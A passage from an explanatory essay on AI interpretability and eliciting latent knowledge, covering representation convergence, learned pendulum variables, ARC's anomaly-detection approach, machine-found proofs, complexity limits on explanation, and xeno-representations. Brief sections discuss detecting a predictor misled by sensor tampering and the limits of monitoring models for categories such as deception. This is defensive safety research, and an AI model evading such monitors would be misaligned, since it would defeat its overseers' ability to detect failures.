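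To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the score many times, and found the level *t* that shuffled data rarely exceeded. They then rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (real score − t) / (1 − t)

Any score below *t* counts as zero. For example, if shuffled data rarely scores above 0.40, a real score of 0.52 becomes 0.12/0.60 = 0.20.

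Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Global measures compare the whole arrangement of activations, including how far apart distant items are. For one common global measure, calibration reduced the correlation between the score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, leaving a much weaker trend. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how near they place them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the original Platonic one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that Huh and colleagues claimed a strong form of agreement but measured a much weaker one.

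Two networks can have the same nearest neighbours and still suggest different concepts. Suppose one network places four pictures at 0, 1, 10 and 11 along a line, and another places them at 0, 5, 11 and 16. Each picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the first network divides the pictures into two clear groups, while the second spaces them almost evenly. Someone looking for a concept would find an obvious boundary in the first network that is hard to see in the second.

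*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested networks that, like the model in the vault, learn to predict how an environment will change. It reports some evidence of convergence, though this depended on the networks' design.

### Agreement with people

Even complete agreement among networks would not show that they agree with people. Faint noise that makes one image classifier label a panda as a gibbon often fools other classifiers too, so networks can share a concept that people don't use. The unnamed cue that networks use to predict a patient's race from X-rays may be another example.

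Networks resemble people in some ways. For example, Huh and colleagues found that language models place the words for colours at roughly the distances people perceive between the colours. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could acquire human concepts even if other concepts would describe the world equally well. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could make networks seem to converge on human concepts when other kinds of intelligence are possible. They expect convergence only for systems that do many tasks, and say that a system built for a single purpose might find shortcuts that do not reflect reality. A network trained only to predict what one vault's camera will show would be such a system.

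*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues against treating convergence as evidence of a single underlying reality. It warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, and calls for tests based on the tasks that representations help networks perform. Such tests would also be more useful for ELK, because the owner needs to know whether she can rely on the predictor's information about her diamond.

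### Four numbers for a double pendulum

In one experiment, a network's variables for a double pendulum looked unfamiliar, even though physicists fully understood the system. A double pendulum is a rod that swings from the end of another swinging rod. Four numbers describe its state, usually the angles of the two rods and how fast those angles change. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to predict the next frames in videos of a double pendulum, without giving it any of these numbers.

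Chen and colleagues then estimated how many independent numbers the network needed from how its activations were spread out. If the activations vary in d independent ways, the number within a short distance r of any given activation grows in proportion to rᵈ. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the number by 4 if d is 2 and by 16 if d is 4. The estimate for the double pendulum was about four, which is correct. They then trained a second network to compress the activations into four numbers.

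When the journal version appeared in 2022, Columbia University's announcement said two of the four numbers loosely matched the angles of the rods. Boyuan Chen said the team had compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but nothing matched perfectly.

However, the four numbers together contained much of the familiar information. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the usual quantities from them, and it recovered both angles with errors of about 10 degrees. It was less accurate about the speeds, with errors of 88 and 127 degrees per second, but it still did much better than with four numbers from a standard statistical summary of the activations.

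Variables can contain familiar information together even if none of them matches a familiar concept individually. For example, someone can describe a rectangle by its sides, 3 and 4, or by its area and perimeter, 12 and 14. Neither the area nor the perimeter corresponds to a side, but anyone who knows both can work out the sides. Both pairs describe the rectangle equally well, and there are endless other descriptions. Nothing in Chen and colleagues' method favored the variables used in physics textbooks.

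Later work suggests that the method caused much of the strangeness. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes the variables that networks find without further constraints as "highly disorganized", and obtains smoother ones by adding constraints. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) requires variables to change continuously over time, and finds some that closely resemble familiar ones, such as a variable for a single pendulum that decreases as the angle increases. The unexplained variables are therefore weak evidence that the network had a concept people lack.

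Chen and colleagues could train a translator for the pendulum because they had correct measurements of its angles for some of the videos. For the vault, nobody has the equivalent data, which would be correct labels for tampering that no person can detect.

### Explanations for algorithms

ARC has since pursued a different approach that does not require translating the predictor's concepts. In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed that an algorithm could look for the reason behind a prediction and check whether it was the usual reason. The prediction that the camera will show a diamond normally comes from calculations that depend on the diamond. If a thief has put a screen in front of the lens, the same prediction comes from calculations that depend on the screen. An algorithm with an explanation of the normal cases could detect that the explanation did not cover this one and raise an alarm, even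 if neither the algorithm nor the owner could identify which calculations were about diamonds.

The owner would learn less from an alarm than from a translator. She would know only that the image had an unusual cause, which might be something harmless, such as a new lamp in the vault. Unless the method can distinguish harmless changes from tampering, people have to investigate every alarm.

It also needs a definition of an explanation that an algorithm can use. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but many facts about a large network probably have no proof short enough to find. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed looser arguments that treat quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a network misbehaves only when two neurons are active together, and each is active on 10% of inputs. The first estimate is that it misbehaves on 1% of inputs. If someone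 then points out that both neurons respond to the same pattern, the estimate could rise to as much as 10%. Another argument might lower it again, whereas no later argument can overturn a correct proof.

In 2025 ARC concentrated on the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights more accurately than by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. This matters most for rare failures. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the failure, but the weights may still contain its cause.

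So far ARC has tried to explain only very small networks in full. In January 2026 it published a collection of them, each with fewer than 1,500 weights and trained on a simple task such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had worked hard on one with 432 weights but still could not fully explain it.

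## A proof no one could follow, and theorems on the limits of explanation

The researchers who could not explain a network with 432 weights already had the concepts needed to describe it, which are multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. Mathematics has a clearer case, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram describes in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025). In 2000 he used theorem-proving software to find a proof about elementary logic, and neither he nor anyone else has made much progress in understanding it since.

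### One axiom for logic

Boolean algebra is the algebra of true and false statements and of operations such as "and", "or" and "not". Logicians can build all of these from one operation, Nand. If a dot stands for Nand, a · b is false when a and b are both true, and true otherwise. For example, a · a means "not a". Wolfram searched through simple formulas for a single axiom, or starting assumption, from which every law of Boolean algebra would follow. He found this one:

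((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c

(Other accounts credit William McCune and colleagues with the first proof that it is enough.)

Checking that Nand obeys the axiom is easy. If c is false, then (a · b) · c and a · c are both true. So (a · c) · a is the same as "not a", and a · ((a · c) · a) is true because a and "not a" are never both true. The whole left side is then true · true, which is false, like c. The case where c is true is no harder. Showing that the axiom is enough by itself takes more work. Even a · b = b · a, which is obvious for Nand, has to be derived from the axiom without using what the dot means.

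The proof works by replacing equals with equals. Suppose the program has already derived two lemmas, or intermediate results:

(a · a) · a = a · (a · a)

a · a = a · ((a · a) · a)

The right side of the second lemma contains the left side of the first. Replacing that part gives a new lemma:

a · a = a · (a · (a · a))

In the proof that a · b = b · a, 47 of the 101 lemmas come from substitutions like this. For the other 54, the program first fills in the variables of both lemmas with longer expressions, so that part of one lemma matches a side of the other. These steps are harder to follow but involve no further ideas.

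The full proof has 307 steps. Proving a · b = b · a takes 104 of them and completes much of the work. Without lemmas, the program would have to apply the axiom 83,314 times to get from a · b to b · a, and one intermediate expression would have more than 63,000 symbols.

But a patient reader could check the steps leading to a · b = b · a in a few days, since the full proof fills about 30 pages, so length is not the main obstacle. She would then know that the result follows and understand every symbol in the proof, but still have no idea why it follows. She could not predict even roughly what would happen if someone changed the axiom slightly, and de Regt requires that kind of ability for intelligibility. The students who saw the rearranged picture before the passage about balloons were in a similar position. Both cases are consistent with premise 1, under which a person needs to understand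 the concepts in an explanation but may need more than that.

### Theorems people know

Wolfram observes that proofs written by people are usually built around "theorems people know". A reader who reaches the Pythagorean theorem halfway through a geometry proof can tell where she is and what she might do next. The machine's proof contains few such theorems. One of its most heavily used lemmas is a · b = b · a. Wolfram could not find the others in the mathematical literature, though his search relied partly on language models.

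Wolfram also tried to create landmarks. Naming the most common expressions hardly shortened the proof. He then had his software prove 1,341 small laws of Nand from the axiom and looked for recurring lemmas. Forty-nine lemmas appeared in every proof, but many were long expressions from near the beginning. Taking all 49 as given cut the proof of a · b = b · a to 51 lemmas without making it easier to understand. For another law, taking two useful results as given cut the proof from 56 steps to 9, but he still found the steps remarkably hard to follow.

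People could memorise pieces of the proof and give each one a name, much as medieval students memorised names for forms of argument. Wolfram thinks this would be pointless unless the pieces were connected to ideas that are useful elsewhere. So naming a concept built from familiar parts will help a person understand very little if she has no other use for the concept.

Wolfram doubts that anyone will ever make the proof understandable. He suspects that it is an example of what he calls computational irreducibility, where the only way to find out what a process does is to run every step. But he has not shown this, and his software doesn't always find the shortest proof. When he tested it on 5,062 lemmas that could be proved in two steps, it most often took four. There may also be a theory that would make the result easy to see. Wolfram mentions cubic equations, where mathematicians found that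 the best way to get some ordinary solutions was to use imaginary numbers, which cancel out at the end. Imaginary numbers were a new concept, so people may need a new concept to understand a proof even if they already know every concept in it.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, with proofs written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three for errors within 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and OpenAI also revised 14 others.

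OpenAI had translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check whether each step follows. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, gives the number as 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. A successful check in Lean is very good evidence that the formal statement is true, but people still have to judge whether that statement captures the original problem, and the check doesn't explain the proof.

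Some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior academic tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. A paper can be unintelligible because it is badly organised or doesn't say where its ideas come from, so his reaction does not show that the model used concepts mathematicians lack. OpenAI has said that future papers should have better explanations and citations. The manuscripts had also been available to mathematicians for only days, compared with 25 years for Wolfram's proof.

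Even a correct and fully checked proof may not give people what they want from mathematics. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that mathematics has goals beyond making true statements, and that people ultimately look to it for understanding. Weatherall and Wolfson go further in *Epistemic Value of Proof*, arguing that a proof can be formally correct without having epistemic value, roughly its worth as a source of knowledge, and that a proof can have this value even if nobody could translate it into a formal system.

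### Short explanations of a lookup table

Wolfram's proof is hard to understand although it is fairly short. For some models, every complete explanation has to be long.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a model f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives all the same answers. Suppose an explanation E settles every answer, and that a reader works out the answers from it by a method that takes c bits to write down. The method and the explanation together then make up a program for f, so they can't be shorter than the shortest one:

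length of E + c ≥ K(f)

An explanation shorter than K(f) − c must therefore get something wrong or leave something out. Shrisha Rao published a theorem of this kind in 2025. According to Cheng's *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), it shows that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs.

Suppose, for example, that a model takes a whole number from 0 to 15 and answers yes or no. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible tables of answers, but only 256 eight-bit explanations. Eight-bit explanations can therefore give every answer for at most 256 of the tables, or one in 256.

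Suppose the model outputs "yes" for every odd number except 11 and "no" for every even number except 6. Several explanations are possible.

| Explanation | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to odd numbers only, but with 6 and 11 switched | Complete | Right on all 16 numbers |
| Yes to odd numbers only | Approximate | Right on 14 of the 16 |
| Below 6, yes to odd numbers only | Local | Right on all 6 numbers it covers |
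| Yes to exactly eight numbers | Partial | True, but settles no single answer |

Adding the two exceptions to the approximate explanation takes about eight bits, since picking out one number from 16 takes four. An explainer with only a few bits to spare has to accept some mistakes or say less. The inequality applies only to complete explanations, so approximate, local and partial ones can be arbitrarily short. The proofs about a card-shuffling network are also partial, because they guarantee a minimum accuracy without specifying every answer.

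Approximation is not always cheap, however. For nearly every table with a million random yes-or-no entries, a description that gets 90% of them right needs about

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits per entry

or roughly 530,000 bits in all. Trained models are unlikely to be this bad. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a model can answer new questions well only if it has picked up regularities in its training data, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. How much shorter is unknown, because no program can calculate K(f) for every model.

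These results are about the length of an explanation, whatever concepts it uses. The reader's method, c, includes the concepts she already has. If she knows what an odd number is, the approximate explanation takes five words. Otherwise someone has to list the numbers or teach her the concept. Teaching her increases c, so the explanation can be shorter, but the total she has to take in is still at least K(f). The inequality therefore supports the qualified form of premise 3, which is about what she can follow from a short explanation, but it doesn't show that there is any concept she can't learn.

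### Four conditions that cannot all hold

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) extended this reasoning to systems that choose their outputs partly at random, as language models and image generators do. They proved that four conditions can't all hold at once: the system operates in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret that explanation.

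They did not need a definition of interpretability. People can only read and remember a limited amount, so an interpretable explanation has to be short, and it is enough to show that no short explanation meets the other conditions. The theorem says, roughly, that

average loss + length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output

apart from terms that grow no faster than a logarithm. The loss is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity, and is low when the system gives a high probability to the outputs that actually occur. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. The system can be any procedure that a computer can carry out, with or without random numbers. An explanation is completely faithful if it distinguishes the system's behaviour from every other and if a program can use it to calculate the probability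 of each output as precisely as anyone wants.

Such a limit follows from an argument about data compression. Someone who has the explanation and an input can calculate the probability p that the system gives to each output. A standard code can then identify the right output in about log₂(1/p) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to produce that output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces it. If right outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the explanation is 2,000 bits long, the average loss, log₂(1/p), must be at least about 8,000 bits, so the system gives the right outputs extremely low probabilities.

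The limit may be modest in practice. A program can always produce an output by containing a copy of it, so an output's complexity can't be much greater than its length. If a chatbot's replies are about a page long, applying the inequality to one reply at a time rules out only explanations shorter than about a page. It rules out much more for a large image, or if someone treats the replies to thousands of prompts as one long output.

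Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that regulators should assume explanations will never be completely faithful. Their theorem is about behavioural faithfulness, which means matching the system's outputs. The same limit would apply to an explanation that also matched every step the system takes, because the steps determine the outputs. But the theorem doesn't limit how faithfully an explanation can describe how a model answered one question, because such an explanation doesn't have to determine the model's answers to all the others.

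### Counting the distinctions a model could make

Pierucci and colleagues' argument for xeno-representations also relies on counting, but it concerns meaning. A xeno-representation is a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They distinguish this from other reasons an AI might be called alien, such as having greater abilities than people, different goals, or ideas that people were unlikely to think of. People could still understand these once someone described them, as grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's sacrifice of a queen.

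The counting argument is that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. The argument assumes a network with infinitely many possible internal states. Every description in English is a finite string of letters, so someone could in principle list and number them all. The table shows which of the first three descriptions apply to each of the first three states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
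|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Description 2 | no | no | yes |
| Description 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The answers down the diagonal are yes, no, yes, and reversing each one gives no, yes, no. Doing this for every description gives a way of sorting the states that differs from the first description on state 1, from the second on state 2, and so on. It therefore matches no description on the list.

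Real networks have a finite but enormous number of states. An activation made of 4,000 16-bit numbers can be in 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ states, and nearly all ways of sorting those states into two groups are too complicated for anyone to write down.

That doesn't mean a trained model uses any of them, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is an empirical question. There are more ways to sort 300 pebbles into two heaps than there are atoms in the observable universe, but that is no reason to think pebbles have properties we can't understand. The infinite version of the argument can't apply to a distinction that a real network makes, because the network's weights are a finite list of numbers that determine how it sorts its inputs. A finite description of the distinction therefore always exists, but it remains an open question whether people could understand any description of it.

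Pierucci and colleagues also describe xeno-representations in two different ways, sometimes as lying outside the concepts people have and sometimes as involving concepts people cannot form. A concept people lack but could learn fits only the first description.

Their research programme does not depend on the counting argument. Researchers would start from something in the model itself rather than look for a human concept such as refusal. They would identify this representation by a set of coordinates or an experimental procedure, then test whether they can detect when it is present, alter it, and measure the effect on the output. They would wait until after these tests to ask whether anyone can say what it means.

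Suppose a team finds a direction that is active in some recipes, some legal letters and no weather reports. They record its coordinates and find that removing it makes the model end its sentences early. Another team can repeat the experiment without a name for the direction. Months later someone might notice that it is active whenever a sentence has not yet reached its main verb. The direction would turn out to represent a familiar idea, but the earlier experiments would still be valid.

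The order of work also matters for safety because people monitor models for categories they can specify, such as deception or harmful intent. Pierucci and colleagues warn that these categories may cover only part of what affects a model's behaviour. Researchers could watch an unnamed direction for unusual activity, but they would not know in advance whether the activity was dangerous.

### Explanatory optimism

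Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour if the intelligence contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain complexity class. The weak version is that people can understand most of its important behaviour. They assume that people have enough time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. The idea is close to Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers.

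Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that both versions need more precise definitions. They leave the class of complexity for others to define, and if it contained only the systems people can understand, the strong version would be true by definition. They suggest that "most" could mean most of the variation in a network's behaviour. But variation can be a poor measure of importance. Inside Claude, the directions linked to single words accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in activations but had most of the effect on reasoning.

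The theorems about length do not refute the conjecture, since it excludes unimportant behaviour and allows for people taking a long time to understand. Wolfram's proof is a harder case. If being able to follow each step counts as understanding, people can already understand the proof, and with enough time they could understand any digital computer in the same way, which would make the conjecture almost trivial. If understanding requires seeing why the result holds, nobody has understood the proof in 25 years. But the theorem prover may not have the kind of knowledge the conjecture is about. It searches for a path through a collection of candidate lemmas, at times more than a million. By contrast, a network that answers new questions correctly has to have learned something general, which in the clock-addition networks was trigonometry.

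Those networks are tiny, so their success is weak evidence about large models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want theorists to state the conjecture formally and then prove or refute it.

### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

Cheng argues that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that human-readable rules cannot fully capture. The main argument is a comparison with expert systems, 1980s programs in which engineers wrote specialists' knowledge as if-then rules.

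1. Suppose that people can fully explain a language model.
2. They then have a set of readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the second step.

The fourth step is true of the expert systems that engineers have built. But the argument works only if it is true of every possible set of rules, which can't be inferred from the history of the 1980s. People wrote the rules by which Stockfish 8 scores a position, as they did for the chess programs of the 1980s, yet Stockfish 8 is much stronger than those programs. A complete set of rules for a language model would be a far better expert system than any so far. The model's weights and the arithmetic that uses them already amount to such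 a set. It is too long for anyone to take in, but length isn't part of Cheng's argument.

Cheng also argues that language and mathematics work with separate concepts and so can't, even in principle, fully capture quantities that all affect one another. When carving meat, for example, the best angle of the wrist depends on the force, the force depends on the width of the gap between the bones, and so on. But physicists routinely describe such systems. The sun and planets all pull on one another continuously, and Newton's laws give the forces in a few lines, although working out the result takes a lot of calculation. Computers also store a language model's weights and activations with finite precision, so rules about separate values can describe them exactly.

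Gödel's theorem limits what a sufficiently complex formal system can prove, but it does not prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself. Programmers have written many short programs that print their own code. The theorem therefore doesn't support another claim in the argument, that models can't explain themselves because such a system can't fully describe itself.

Even if some of a model's behaviour had no readable explanation, that behaviour might not be what makes the model valuable. A table of random answers is about as hard to explain as a table can be, yet it is worthless. Researchers have partly explained some useful abilities, such as how GPT-J adds numbers. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable for science and safety, and reads Rao's theorem as making the weaker claim that a simpler explanation has to give up some accuracy. The theorem doesn't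 show that the lost accuracy concerns the behaviour that makes a model valuable.

The argument is more persuasive as an account of why skills are hard to put into words. Cheng's main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, who guides his knife through the gaps between an ox's bones. He can't tell an apprentice how to do it, but Cheng says the apprentice can learn through long practice. In this respect, his skill is like the baker's feel for dough.
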